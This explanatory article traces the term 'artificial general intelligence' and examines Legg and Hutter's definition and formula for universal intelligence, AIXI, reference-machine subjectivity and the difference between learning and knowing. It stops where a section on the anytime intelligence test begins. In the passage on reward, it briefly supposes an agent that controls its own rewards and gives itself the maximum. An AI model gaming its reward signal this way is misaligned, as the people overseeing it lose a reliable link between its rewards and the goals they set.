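# Defining artificial general intelligence: achieving goals across environments, and learning versus knowing

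## Where the term came from and the ideas needed to read the definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence rather than a single purpose. A chess program can only play chess and a route planner can only plan routes, but a person can learn to do both, as well as cook, keep accounts and settle an argument between children. AGI research aims to build machines with a similar range. Researchers have never agreed on how wide that range has to be, how well the machine must perform across it, or whether the machine must be able to widen it by itself.

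For a long time this mattered mainly to specialists, but it now matters to investors and governments too, because several companies have made AGI their stated goal. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or might be imminent. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), observed that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and that by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

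### How the name arose

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that two technologies could set off a runaway arms race. One was machines that assemble goods, and copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. The other was AI able to run a war economy without people.

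Late in the paper, Gubrud defined the term as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare nine ways of defining AGI in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper. They object that matching the brain's complexity concerns how a system works, while a definition should concern what it can do. The objection fits Gubrud's first clause better than the rest of his paper, because he went on to write that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, and that what mattered was whether they could replace people at work. He also saw that software has an advantage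 over the people it replaces, since each new copy doesn't need a "20-year educational process".

The phrase became popular through a different source, a book on ambitious AI projects that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were compiling in the early 2000s. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that he thought this title too edgy because specialised programs are real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

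Accounts differ slightly on when Legg suggested the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel remembers the date as "2002 or so" and writes that he heard about Gubrud only some years later. The term was certainly in use by August 22, 2002, because a draft chapter of that date, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

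Goertzel was lukewarm about the term but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for a program like the chess champion Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The word "general" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The two editors also rejected "human-level intelligence". People's abilities vary so much from task to task, they reasoned, that it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine with a very different design.

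The preface to the finished book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), defines AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. Others in the same circle put more emphasis on learning. Voss described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", and Wang and Goertzel, in the *Introduction* to a later volume, included generalising to "fundamentally new areas". Gubrud's systems also acquire knowledge, but he judged them by the range of jobs they could take over.

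### The contrast with narrow AI

The name also distinguished AGI from what Goertzel and Pennachin called "narrow AI", such as programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. They said most of the field was working on narrow AI. According to Temple University's online overview, *Artificial General Intelligence*, AI began with the general aim, but the mainstream moved to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had come to see how hard the general problem was. Goertzel told Musser that by the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

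In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue and an attempt to get back to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that split the field into people doing meaningful work and everybody else.

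There was a technical disagreement behind the quarrel over status. Much narrow research rested on the assumption that solutions to separate subproblems could be combined into a general system. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel expected them to combine much less well than people believed. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind.

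Later events have not strongly supported either camp. Bryson points out that work on games and other narrow goals helped to advance machine intelligence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, yet they can write code, do some mathematics and work in many languages. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that this task is special because predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world. If he is right, training on a narrow task can produce broad ability, but only if the task is well chosen.

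### Agents, environments and kinds of learning

The formal definitions of intelligence use terms from the study of trial-and-error learning. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is an *agent* because it receives observations from its bumper and sensors and chooses actions, such as turning left. Its *environment* is whatever it acts in, which here is the flat. Each action leads to a new observation, such as the bumper detecting a chair leg after the cleaner rolls forward. In the formal definitions, the environment also returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The cleaner might get one point for each gram of dust and lose twenty for getting stuck under the sofa. The reward represents the goal, so the cleaner would have a different task if the owner awarded points for quietness instead.

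A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from everything it has seen so far. A cheap cleaner might drive straight until it hits something and then turn at random. A more expensive one draws a map as it goes and heads for the parts of the flat it has not covered. The expensive cleaner's rule never changes, but the machine does better in its second week than on its first day because the rule uses the map. A fixed policy can therefore include learning, so an agent's total reward alone does not show how much of it came from what the agent knew at the start and how much from what it learned along the way.

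During *training*, the developer of a language model runs it on enormous quantities of text and practice tasks and adjusts it to reduce its errors. These adjustments change the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. After release, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, whereas a human driver keeps improving on the road after lessons end.

A model with fixed weights can still learn. If someone types the house rules of a family card game into a chat, a capable model will follow them for the rest of the conversation. This is *in-context learning*, improvement within one session from what is in the model's input. In a new chat the next day, the model by itself retains nothing about the game. *Continual learning* means keeping what is learned after release and building on it across sessions and tasks. For example, a new waiter may know the regulars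 by his second month and the wine list by his third, and use what he knows about the regulars to recommend wines to them.

Engineers can blur this line with a *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. A harness could save the card-game rules to a file and add them to the model's input the next day. It is then hard to tell whether a test has measured the model's ability or the harness's. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and outsiders may be unable to separate them. They admit this is awkward, because it makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

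### Breadth, level and the origin of an ability

It helps to distinguish three properties that definitions of AGI often conflate: breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do), level (how well it does them) and origin (how it acquired the ability to do them).

The breadth of a system's abilities does not determine their level. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. People now tend to combine the two when they speak of AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many of them really mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond any human. For Goertzel, "the human level is an arbitrary point", and a system could be general well below it.

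Morris and colleagues grade performance and generality separately, on the two axes of a grid. They measure generality by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, so it depends on where the standard is set. They judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 matched at least the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, but were only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most other tasks. These chatbots were therefore narrow by the stricter standard and general by the looser one, so two people could agree about what a chatbot did and still disagree about whether it was general.

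Where an ability came from is harder to see, because the finished performance may not show it. A passage on LessWrong, an online forum that has long covered AI, explains the idea with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans did not have time to evolve specific abilities for driving or algebra, but they learn both within a lifetime. An AGI in this sense can likewise learn subjects it knew nothing about when it was first switched on.

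Machines can acquire an ability in each of these ways. In Cyc, a project that began in the mid-1980s, experts type common-sense knowledge into a database in logical form, so its knowledge is built in. A language model's French is trained in, while the family card game is something it learned on the spot. People disagree about how much this matters. An early program, the General Problem Solver, solved several sorts of puzzle by splitting a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with them. Pennachin and Goertzel would not call those puzzles general problems, because "there is no learning involved".

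A system's *repertoire* is the set of tasks it can do at a given moment without learning anything more. Its *capacity to learn* is its ability to add tasks to that set. Gubrud's definition addresses level by comparing the system with the brain, breadth with the phrase "any phase" of operations, and origin with the word "acquire". Goertzel and Pennachin's covers breadth and learning, but sets no level beyond requiring that the problems be complex. Some imaginable machines would fit one definition better than the other. A machine with a vast repertoire, fixed on the day of its release, could come close to passing Gubrud's test of replacing people at work, at least until the work changed, but it would fail Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement to learn. A machine like a bright child, with a small repertoire and a great capacity to learn, would be useless for the factory work in Gubrud's test,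 though it might develop into what Goertzel and Pennachin had in mind.

The best-known rough definition, from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is that a generally intelligent system can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition does not specify how the system gets that ability, so it leaves open whether generality lies in what a system can already do or in its capacity to learn what it cannot yet do.

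## The rough definition: achieving goals in a wide range of environments

In the mid-2000s Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, wanted a definition of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots. IQ tests didn't help, because an IQ only ranks a person against other people. So they began collecting other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own.

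Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in existing definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, it involves succeeding at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different objectives and surroundings. Intelligence, they wrote, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that combines all three features in one sentence.

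Legg and Hutter's sentence is a fair summary of one large family of definitions, but it isn't an average of all the definitions in their collection. They did not count how often each feature occurred. They had also published the same sentence a year earlier, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), based on six definitions. Their fullest derivation, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starts from ten, which they chose because they thought the ten took a similar perspective.

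All 18 definitions from dictionaries and groups mention learning, adapting, acquiring knowledge or profiting from experience. Most of the AI researchers' definitions mention none of these, and neither does Legg and Hutter's, though they considered learning "implicit" in it.

### The sentence word by word

The verb "measures" makes intelligence a matter of degree, with no threshold for counting as intelligent. "Ability" refers to what an agent can bring about, not how. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, but they avoid listing which capacities an agent needs, since a machine might have some that people lack. Their definition therefore covers machines that work nothing like a brain, whether or not they are conscious.

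"Ability" also excludes luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. A sensible player soon says "Yes" every time, without knowing that the man will shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A very dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive. The sensible player is still more intelligent, because intelligence here means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows.

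Because the definition requires an agent to achieve goals, knowledge that the agent never uses doesn't count as intelligence. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with "knowledge possessed", and Legg and Hutter ask whether that would make a library intelligent. A library may hold everything known about malaria, but it doesn't use that knowledge to treat anyone.

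The definition allows almost any goal. The goal doesn't have to involve survival or be useful to people, so a machine that skilfully pursued a pointless or cruel aim would still be intelligent. Somebody has to decide what counts as a goal, though, and "getting good grades" means nothing to a system that doesn't understand schools. Legg and Hutter use rewards so that the agent doesn't need to understand the goal in advance. This makes the goal definite, but whoever designs the test still has to judge what deserves a reward.

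"Environments" has a much broader meaning than usual. It covers situations, tasks and problems, so a game of noughts and crosses is an environment. Because the environment gives out the rewards, it also contains the goal. It even contains the agent's body, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out, since the agent itself only takes in information and sends out instructions. A robot with a stronger arm is not more intelligent on this account; it simply has a more convenient environment. "A wide range" then excludes specialists, without specifying how wide the range must be or requiring it to match the human one. (Whether any agent could cope with every possible environment is a separate question.)

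### Three other versions

Goertzel had published a similar definition in 1993, describing intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. He explained in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002) that, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent when the goals it can achieve have greater total complexity, and when it achieves them in more complex environments. This gives more weight to difficulty and less to breadth than Legg and Hutter's definition does. A system that could only run a national power grid, but did so superbly, might rate well by Goertzel's wording and badly by theirs. Goertzel sometimes included breadth, as in his January 2002 mailing-list post *intelligence*, where he wrote of "a variety of complex goals".

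Complexity is an imperfect stand-in for difficulty, however. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent could get a perfect score by doing nothing. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which criticizes both definitions, treats them as fundamentally in agreement, with Goertzel's closer to practical concerns. Goertzel has since become less attached to defining intelligence as achieving goals. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he considers skill at achieving goals only one aspect of intelligence, alongside others such as growth and choice, and doubts that any single number could measure the whole.

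In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers, and "cross-domain" corresponds to "a wide range of environments". The definition adds efficiency, because Yudkowsky wanted to divide an agent's steering power by the resources it uses. He explained in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that he did not want natural selection to look as intelligent as humans. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, but it took 3.85 billion years and an astronomical number of trials, and Yudkowsky thought human engineers given the same time and trials would do overwhelmingly better.

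The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving", a reminder to pay attention to resources, not a usable formula. Legg and Hutter reject adding resources to the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. That seems right about ordinary usage, but it does not answer the example of natural selection. Their own approach partly does, because it favours agents that learn quickly from experience, and natural selection learns extremely slowly. The remaining disagreement is mostly about computing power.

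The simplest version is in Ngo (2020). *AGI safety from first principles* gives Legg's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. When a reader pointed out that Legg had written something else, Ngo replied that he had wanted to make the definition accessible to people who had not studied reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that works with agents and rewards. He reasoned that an environment can fairly be called a task because it already contains a goal, and that the word "cognitive" stops readers from thinking that physical strength counts. The rewording is accurate but shifts the emphasis, because a list of tasks can sound like an exam that a system could have prepared for, rather than a place where it has to find its way around. Ngo did not intend that reading, since he went straight on to distinguish systems optimised for each task from systems that can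 work out how to do new tasks with little or no specific training.

### Deep Blue, thermostats, cockroaches and a bored child

Legg and Hutter accept that their measure ranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a crude program that merely keeps a table of which actions have worked. The crude program ranks higher because it gets at least a little better in a great many environments, while Deep Blue is good only at chess. This ranking may seem odd, since Deep Blue outplayed the best human at such a demanding game. Legg and Hutter reply that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

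A thermostat poses the opposite problem, because it seems to satisfy the definition too easily. It can achieve its goal in many different buildings and climates, but these are small variations on one task. If it were rewarded for keeping the room quiet instead of warm, it would still switch the heating on and off. It therefore scores close to zero, which is acceptable if the definition treats intelligence as a matter of degree. The engineer James Albus, whom MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) quotes with approval, wanted a scale that ran from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. Those who would rather exclude thermostats can follow Goertzel and specify "complex goals". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a way to grade that complexity: things without a goal are not agents, agents with a single unified goal rank low, and those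 that can break a complex goal into subgoals rank higher.

Cockroaches feed and multiply in a wider range of places than most animals, and bacteria live almost everywhere, so they might seem more intelligent than humans if intelligence is achieving goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter wrote that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. One could change the definition to require a wide range of goals as well, but the technical meaning of "environment" makes that hardly necessary, since a new habitat with the same goal of feeding and multiplying adds little to the range. The comparison also confuses the species with the individual. Bacteria as a group live in both hot springs and human intestines, but a bacterium from the intestine would die in the spring. Natural selection did most of the adapting over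 many generations, and no single bacterium could repeat it.

The bored child is a harder case. The reader who questioned Ngo's wording asked about a child who has no particular interest in doing Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Most people would consider this child just as intelligent as an equally able child who tries hard. The definition allows for this, because it refers to an ability to achieve goals, which the bored child has. But someone who measures intelligence by adding up the rewards an agent collects will give the child a low score. Legg and Hutter answer that intelligence which an agent has no wish to use would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". This is reasonable for engineers choosing between machines, but it is not what people mean when they say that a child could do better. A tester could also offer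 a reward that the child does care about, such as sweets, but if the child still refused, the tester would learn nothing about the child's ability. An earlier wording of Ngo's essay avoided the problem by separating the ability to understand a task from the motivation to do it well, and using "intelligence" only for the ability.

### How learning enters

Legg and Hutter argue that succeeding in many environments requires learning. The definitions they had gathered emphasise learning and experience, and from this they infer that the agent does not fully know its environment and may meet situations that nobody could have anticipated. Such an agent cannot have the right response ready for every situation, so it must learn and adapt.

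In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. In one casino each coin lands heads nine times in ten, and in another each lands tails nine times in ten. A player who always guesses two heads will win 81% of the rounds in the first casino and 1% in the second. No single guess works well in both, and the casinos look the same from outside, so the player can't tell in advance which guess to make. But a player who watches a few rounds and then guesses the most common result will soon win about 81% of the rounds in either casino. When environments look the same at the start but require different behaviour, an agent has to adapt to do well in all of them.

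This is a limited kind of adaptation, though. The player might already have known the best strategy for each casino and only needed to find out which one it was in, which is very different from learning a game it had never seen. A machine with a large enough repertoire could handle a wide range of environments the same way, by recognising each one and applying what it already knew.

Legg and Hutter accept an extreme form of this. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Nobody could build such a table, but Legg and Hutter write that if an agent did use one to succeed in a wide range of environments, "we simply do not care". Elsewhere in the paper, they come close to the opposite view. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child learns quickly but makes mistakes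 an adult would avoid. They answer that being able to solve a hard problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence", and that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible. A table of ready-made answers would have no intelligence by that standard, because it cannot learn.

The two passages are hard to reconcile, but the wording of the definition favours the first because it refers to what an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter say learning is "implicit" because it enables an agent to succeed, which makes it a means to an end. An agent needs to learn in environments that neither it nor its designers foresaw, but it may need to learn very little in environments they prepared for. How much learning the definition requires therefore depends on which environments belong to the "wide range", which the definition does not specify.

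### Working with an imprecise definition

Legg and Hutter called the sentence an informal working definition and expected some researchers to reject it. They argued in 2006 that even those researchers would want machines that could flexibly succeed at many kinds of problem, so the definition described a worthwhile aim whether or not it captured the true meaning of "intelligence". Another advantage was that they could express it mathematically.

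MIRI defended imprecision more generally, against experts who declined to discuss AGI because nobody had defined it. Its example was the self-driving car. People have used that phrase loosely since the 1930s, and it is unclear whether it should cover a car that follows a buried cable, or the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2% of the way. The vagueness doesn't seem to have held engineers back. Progress towards AGI is somewhat harder to judge, because car engineers could measure their progress by counting accidents and miles driven without help. AI researchers also had plenty of precise measures but, as MIRI acknowledged, found it difficult to tell how much progress on any of them contributed to AGI. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview, Ngo described AGI as AI that performs about as well as humans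 on a wide range of tasks, and added that this was "not a very precise definition".

To compare two machines, we first have to choose the environments and how much weight each one gets, which the definition leaves out. If one machine is better at chemistry and another at painting, which is more intelligent depends on the weights. MIRI suggested giving more weight to what people care about, so that science would count for more than abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole. Goertzel had taken a similar approach in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), which measures an agent against a chosen distribution of goals and environments. With this approach, two people who care about different things can rank the same machines differently.

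The length of time over which an agent is judged matters just as much. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns a full point every turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns the second is ahead, by 936 to about 900. An impatient judge and a patient one would disagree about which agent is better, and the rough definition doesn't settle it. It also doesn't limit how much computing an agent may use between turns. Legg and Hutter's formula specifies the environments, the weights and the treatment of time, but they deliberately left computing out.

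## The formula behind the rough definition

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single score. It treats the agent as a policy, π, and adds up how well that policy does in each environment, μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. The other factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is the environment's weight, which falls as its complexity, K(μ), rises. Legg and Hutter call the result, Υ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

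### Reward, complexity and weight

The agent and the environment take turns for ever, and V is the sum of all the rewards, averaged over any randomness. That sum could be infinite, so it needs a limit. The usual solution is to discount later rewards. If each turn of delay reduces a reward by 5%, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten turns away and just over 0.004 when it is a hundred turns away, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want a fixed horizon, because some task will always need a longer one. They instead allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. One environment may give the whole amount on the first turn and another may spread it over a million turns, so how far ahead the agent needs to plan depends on the environment.

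The sum includes only computable environments, but these can still involve chance. A short program can give the odds of a coin toss even though no program can predict the result. Legg and Hutter also argue that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, would exclude our universe from the sum.

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. The length of a program depends on its language, so the formula needs a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one whose shortest program is 13 bits long has a weight of 1/8,192.

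Some environments have to weigh more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Unequal weights are also Legg and Hutter's answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, which count all problems equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A polynomial with five terms fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that wrong. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of intelligence, so they chose weights under which using it helps on average. The example is better evidence about what people call intelligent than about how the world works, since whoever wrote the question picked a simple rule on purpose.

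To check that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly, Legg and Hutter imagine some small environments. One rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. A program that tracks only how much reward each action has brought will miss this pattern, but one that also considers its last action will find it. Another environment is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a very small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one on the way down. An agent that plans one turn ahead climbs only by accident, while one that plans two turns ahead climbs deliberately. More memory and more foresight both raise Υ. Legg and Hutter admit that with more complicated agents, it is usually hard to prove which one would score higher.

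### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described before he and Legg published the formula. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), the symbol for the weighted mixture of all environments.

AIXI starts by treating every computable environment μ as possible, with the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Each observation makes some environments less likely and rules others out. Before every action, AIXI considers every possible future in the remaining environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest score because its initial beliefs match the formula's weights exactly. This result is less surprising because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI.

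The agent with the best overall score may not be the best in a given environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI, unlike other agents, does not start with much knowledge about our world. Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they do, but some never finish, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. Even if the values of K were known, weighing every possible future would take an impossible amount of computing.

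### Learning and knowing in two small environments

A small example shows how the formula treats learning. Suppose there are only two environments, each with a 3-bit program and therefore a weight of 1/8. Both last ten turns, and on each turn the agent presses "left" or "right". In one environment, each "left" earns a reward of 0.1 and each "right" earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed.

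An agent that always presses left earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, so it scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.125. A second agent tries left and switches to right if left earns nothing. It also earns 1 in the first environment, but in the second it wastes a turn and earns 0.9. It scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2375, so learning nearly doubles the score. No agent can do better, because the environments look identical on the first turn and any first guess will be wrong in one of them.

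Now suppose the first observation names the environment and the weights stay the same. An agent with a stored table of two answers, one for each name, earns 1 in both environments and scores 0.25.

| Policy | Reward where "left" pays | Reward where "right" pays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Try left, switch if unpaid | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2375 |
| Stored table, environment named at the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

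Learning therefore raises an agent's score under the formula only when the agent has to discover which environment it is in. If it can tell immediately, it scores the same whether it remembers the right answer or works it out.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove something similar about much cleverer agents, using a version of the formula that discounts later rewards. For any agent, even AIXI, there is a table of what it would do on each of its first *k* turns after every possible history. A machine that looks up its actions in this table, and then repeats one action forever, will score almost as well as the original, because the rewards after turn *k* count for so little. With a discount of 5% per turn, 90 turns are enough to come within 0.01 of the original's score. Even if the environment could send only two different signals, the table would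 need more than a billion billion billion entries, and nobody could fill it in for AIXI, since that would mean computing what AIXI does. But the proof establishes that we cannot tell from a score, however high, where an ability came from.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the score. Legg and Hutter wanted machines that work, by whatever means. In theory, their sum includes every computable environment, so a machine with a high score would rarely fail unexpectedly. But a real test can use only a sample of environments, and a machine could memorise the sample and fail everywhere else. The AI researcher François Chollet later proposed a rival formula that accounts for a system's prior knowledge and experience.

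### The choice of reference machine

An environment with a short program on one reference machine may need a long program on another, which changes its weight. Legg and Hutter point out that this difference is limited, because any reference machine can imitate any other by using a translation program. Changing machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program. But since each bit halves the weight, even a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter accept that a new reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. If the "left" environment in the example took 2 bits and the "right" environment 6, "always left" would score 0.25 and "always right" about 0.016. A machine that swapped the two program lengths would reverse the scores.

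Leike and Hutter show how much damage a bad choice of reference machine can do. For any policy that a program could carry out, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives another reward once the agent deviates. On a suitably contrived reference machine, this environment has a very short program, so AIXI initially considers it very likely. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because the punishing environment looks normal as long as AIXI follows the policy.

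It follows that an AIXI based on one machine can get nearly the lowest possible score when another machine supplies the weights, and that any computable policy, including "do nothing", gets nearly the highest possible score for some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

The choice of reference machine matters much less for agents that only make predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that if the task is to predict a sequence that follows a computable rule, a different reference machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, but that for AIXI "there can be no invariance theorem" of this kind. This is because a predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed, while an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief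 can keep it away from the evidence that would correct it.

Banning contrived machines would require a way to say which machines are natural, and nobody has found a good one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from some ordinary machine just moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine, as Leike and Hutter say. It would also let in some bad machines. For example, a machine can make AIXI obey a policy as simple as "do nothing" whenever it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. The translator in one direction then needs at most 10 bits, and the policy adds little to the translator in the other.

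More exploration would help AIXI escape its false beliefs, but the version Leike and Hutter discuss has to try actions already known to be very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. More exploration would also change only the agent, so the scores would still depend on the reference machine.

The proofs concern worst cases, in which somebody has designed the machine to mislead. They show that the formula involves subjective choices, but not that using two ordinary programming languages would lead to very different rankings of agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, discuss milder choices. A machine resembling Lisp, a programming language that handles lists well, would give more weight to environments that involve lists. A machine modelled on the real world would weight each challenge by how likely it is in reality. Choosing a reference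 machine means deciding what an agent should expect before it has seen anything, so the formula includes a form of prior knowledge after all.

### Computability, computing time and reward

Because nobody can compute K, nobody can compute Υ either. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which need not also be a test. They compare intelligence to randomness. A random sequence has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people look for as many as they can. If randomness were defined as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. The comparison is good, and it also explains why a fixed list of problems makes a poor definition of intelligence. But an uncomputable definition is useful for measurement only if different approximations to it roughly agree, and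 the problem with reference machines is a reason to doubt that they will.

The formula also lets an agent compute for as long as it likes between turns. Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include computing limits in the definition. If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent has to work within them anyway. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to say that the resulting, enormously powerful machines were not intelligent.

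Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, disagree. They argue that ignoring time makes building an intelligent machine look easier than it is, because an exhaustive search of the possibilities might be good enough. They also ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one with the same results. The formula does favour agents that learn in few turns, but a program that took a century over each move would score no lower for it. That is hard to accept in a measure of success in the real world, where the environment usually changes while the agent is deciding.

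Using reward to represent goals raises a different problem because, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, rewards don't come from the universe. In people, they come from inside, like the pain of touching something hot. But a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include this system in the environment only to keep the formula simple.

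Rewards also make it hard to separate learning how to do a task from learning what the task is. An experimenter can't explain the goal to a rat, so the rat has to discover from its rewards both what to do and how to do it. Legg and Hutter warn that the results need careful interpretation for this reason. In the two-environment example, the switching agent could press "right" but lost a turn because it didn't know what its goal was.

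### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any animal or machine, however fast or slow. An examiner could stop it at any time and get an estimate of the subject's intelligence, and the estimate would improve the longer the test ran.

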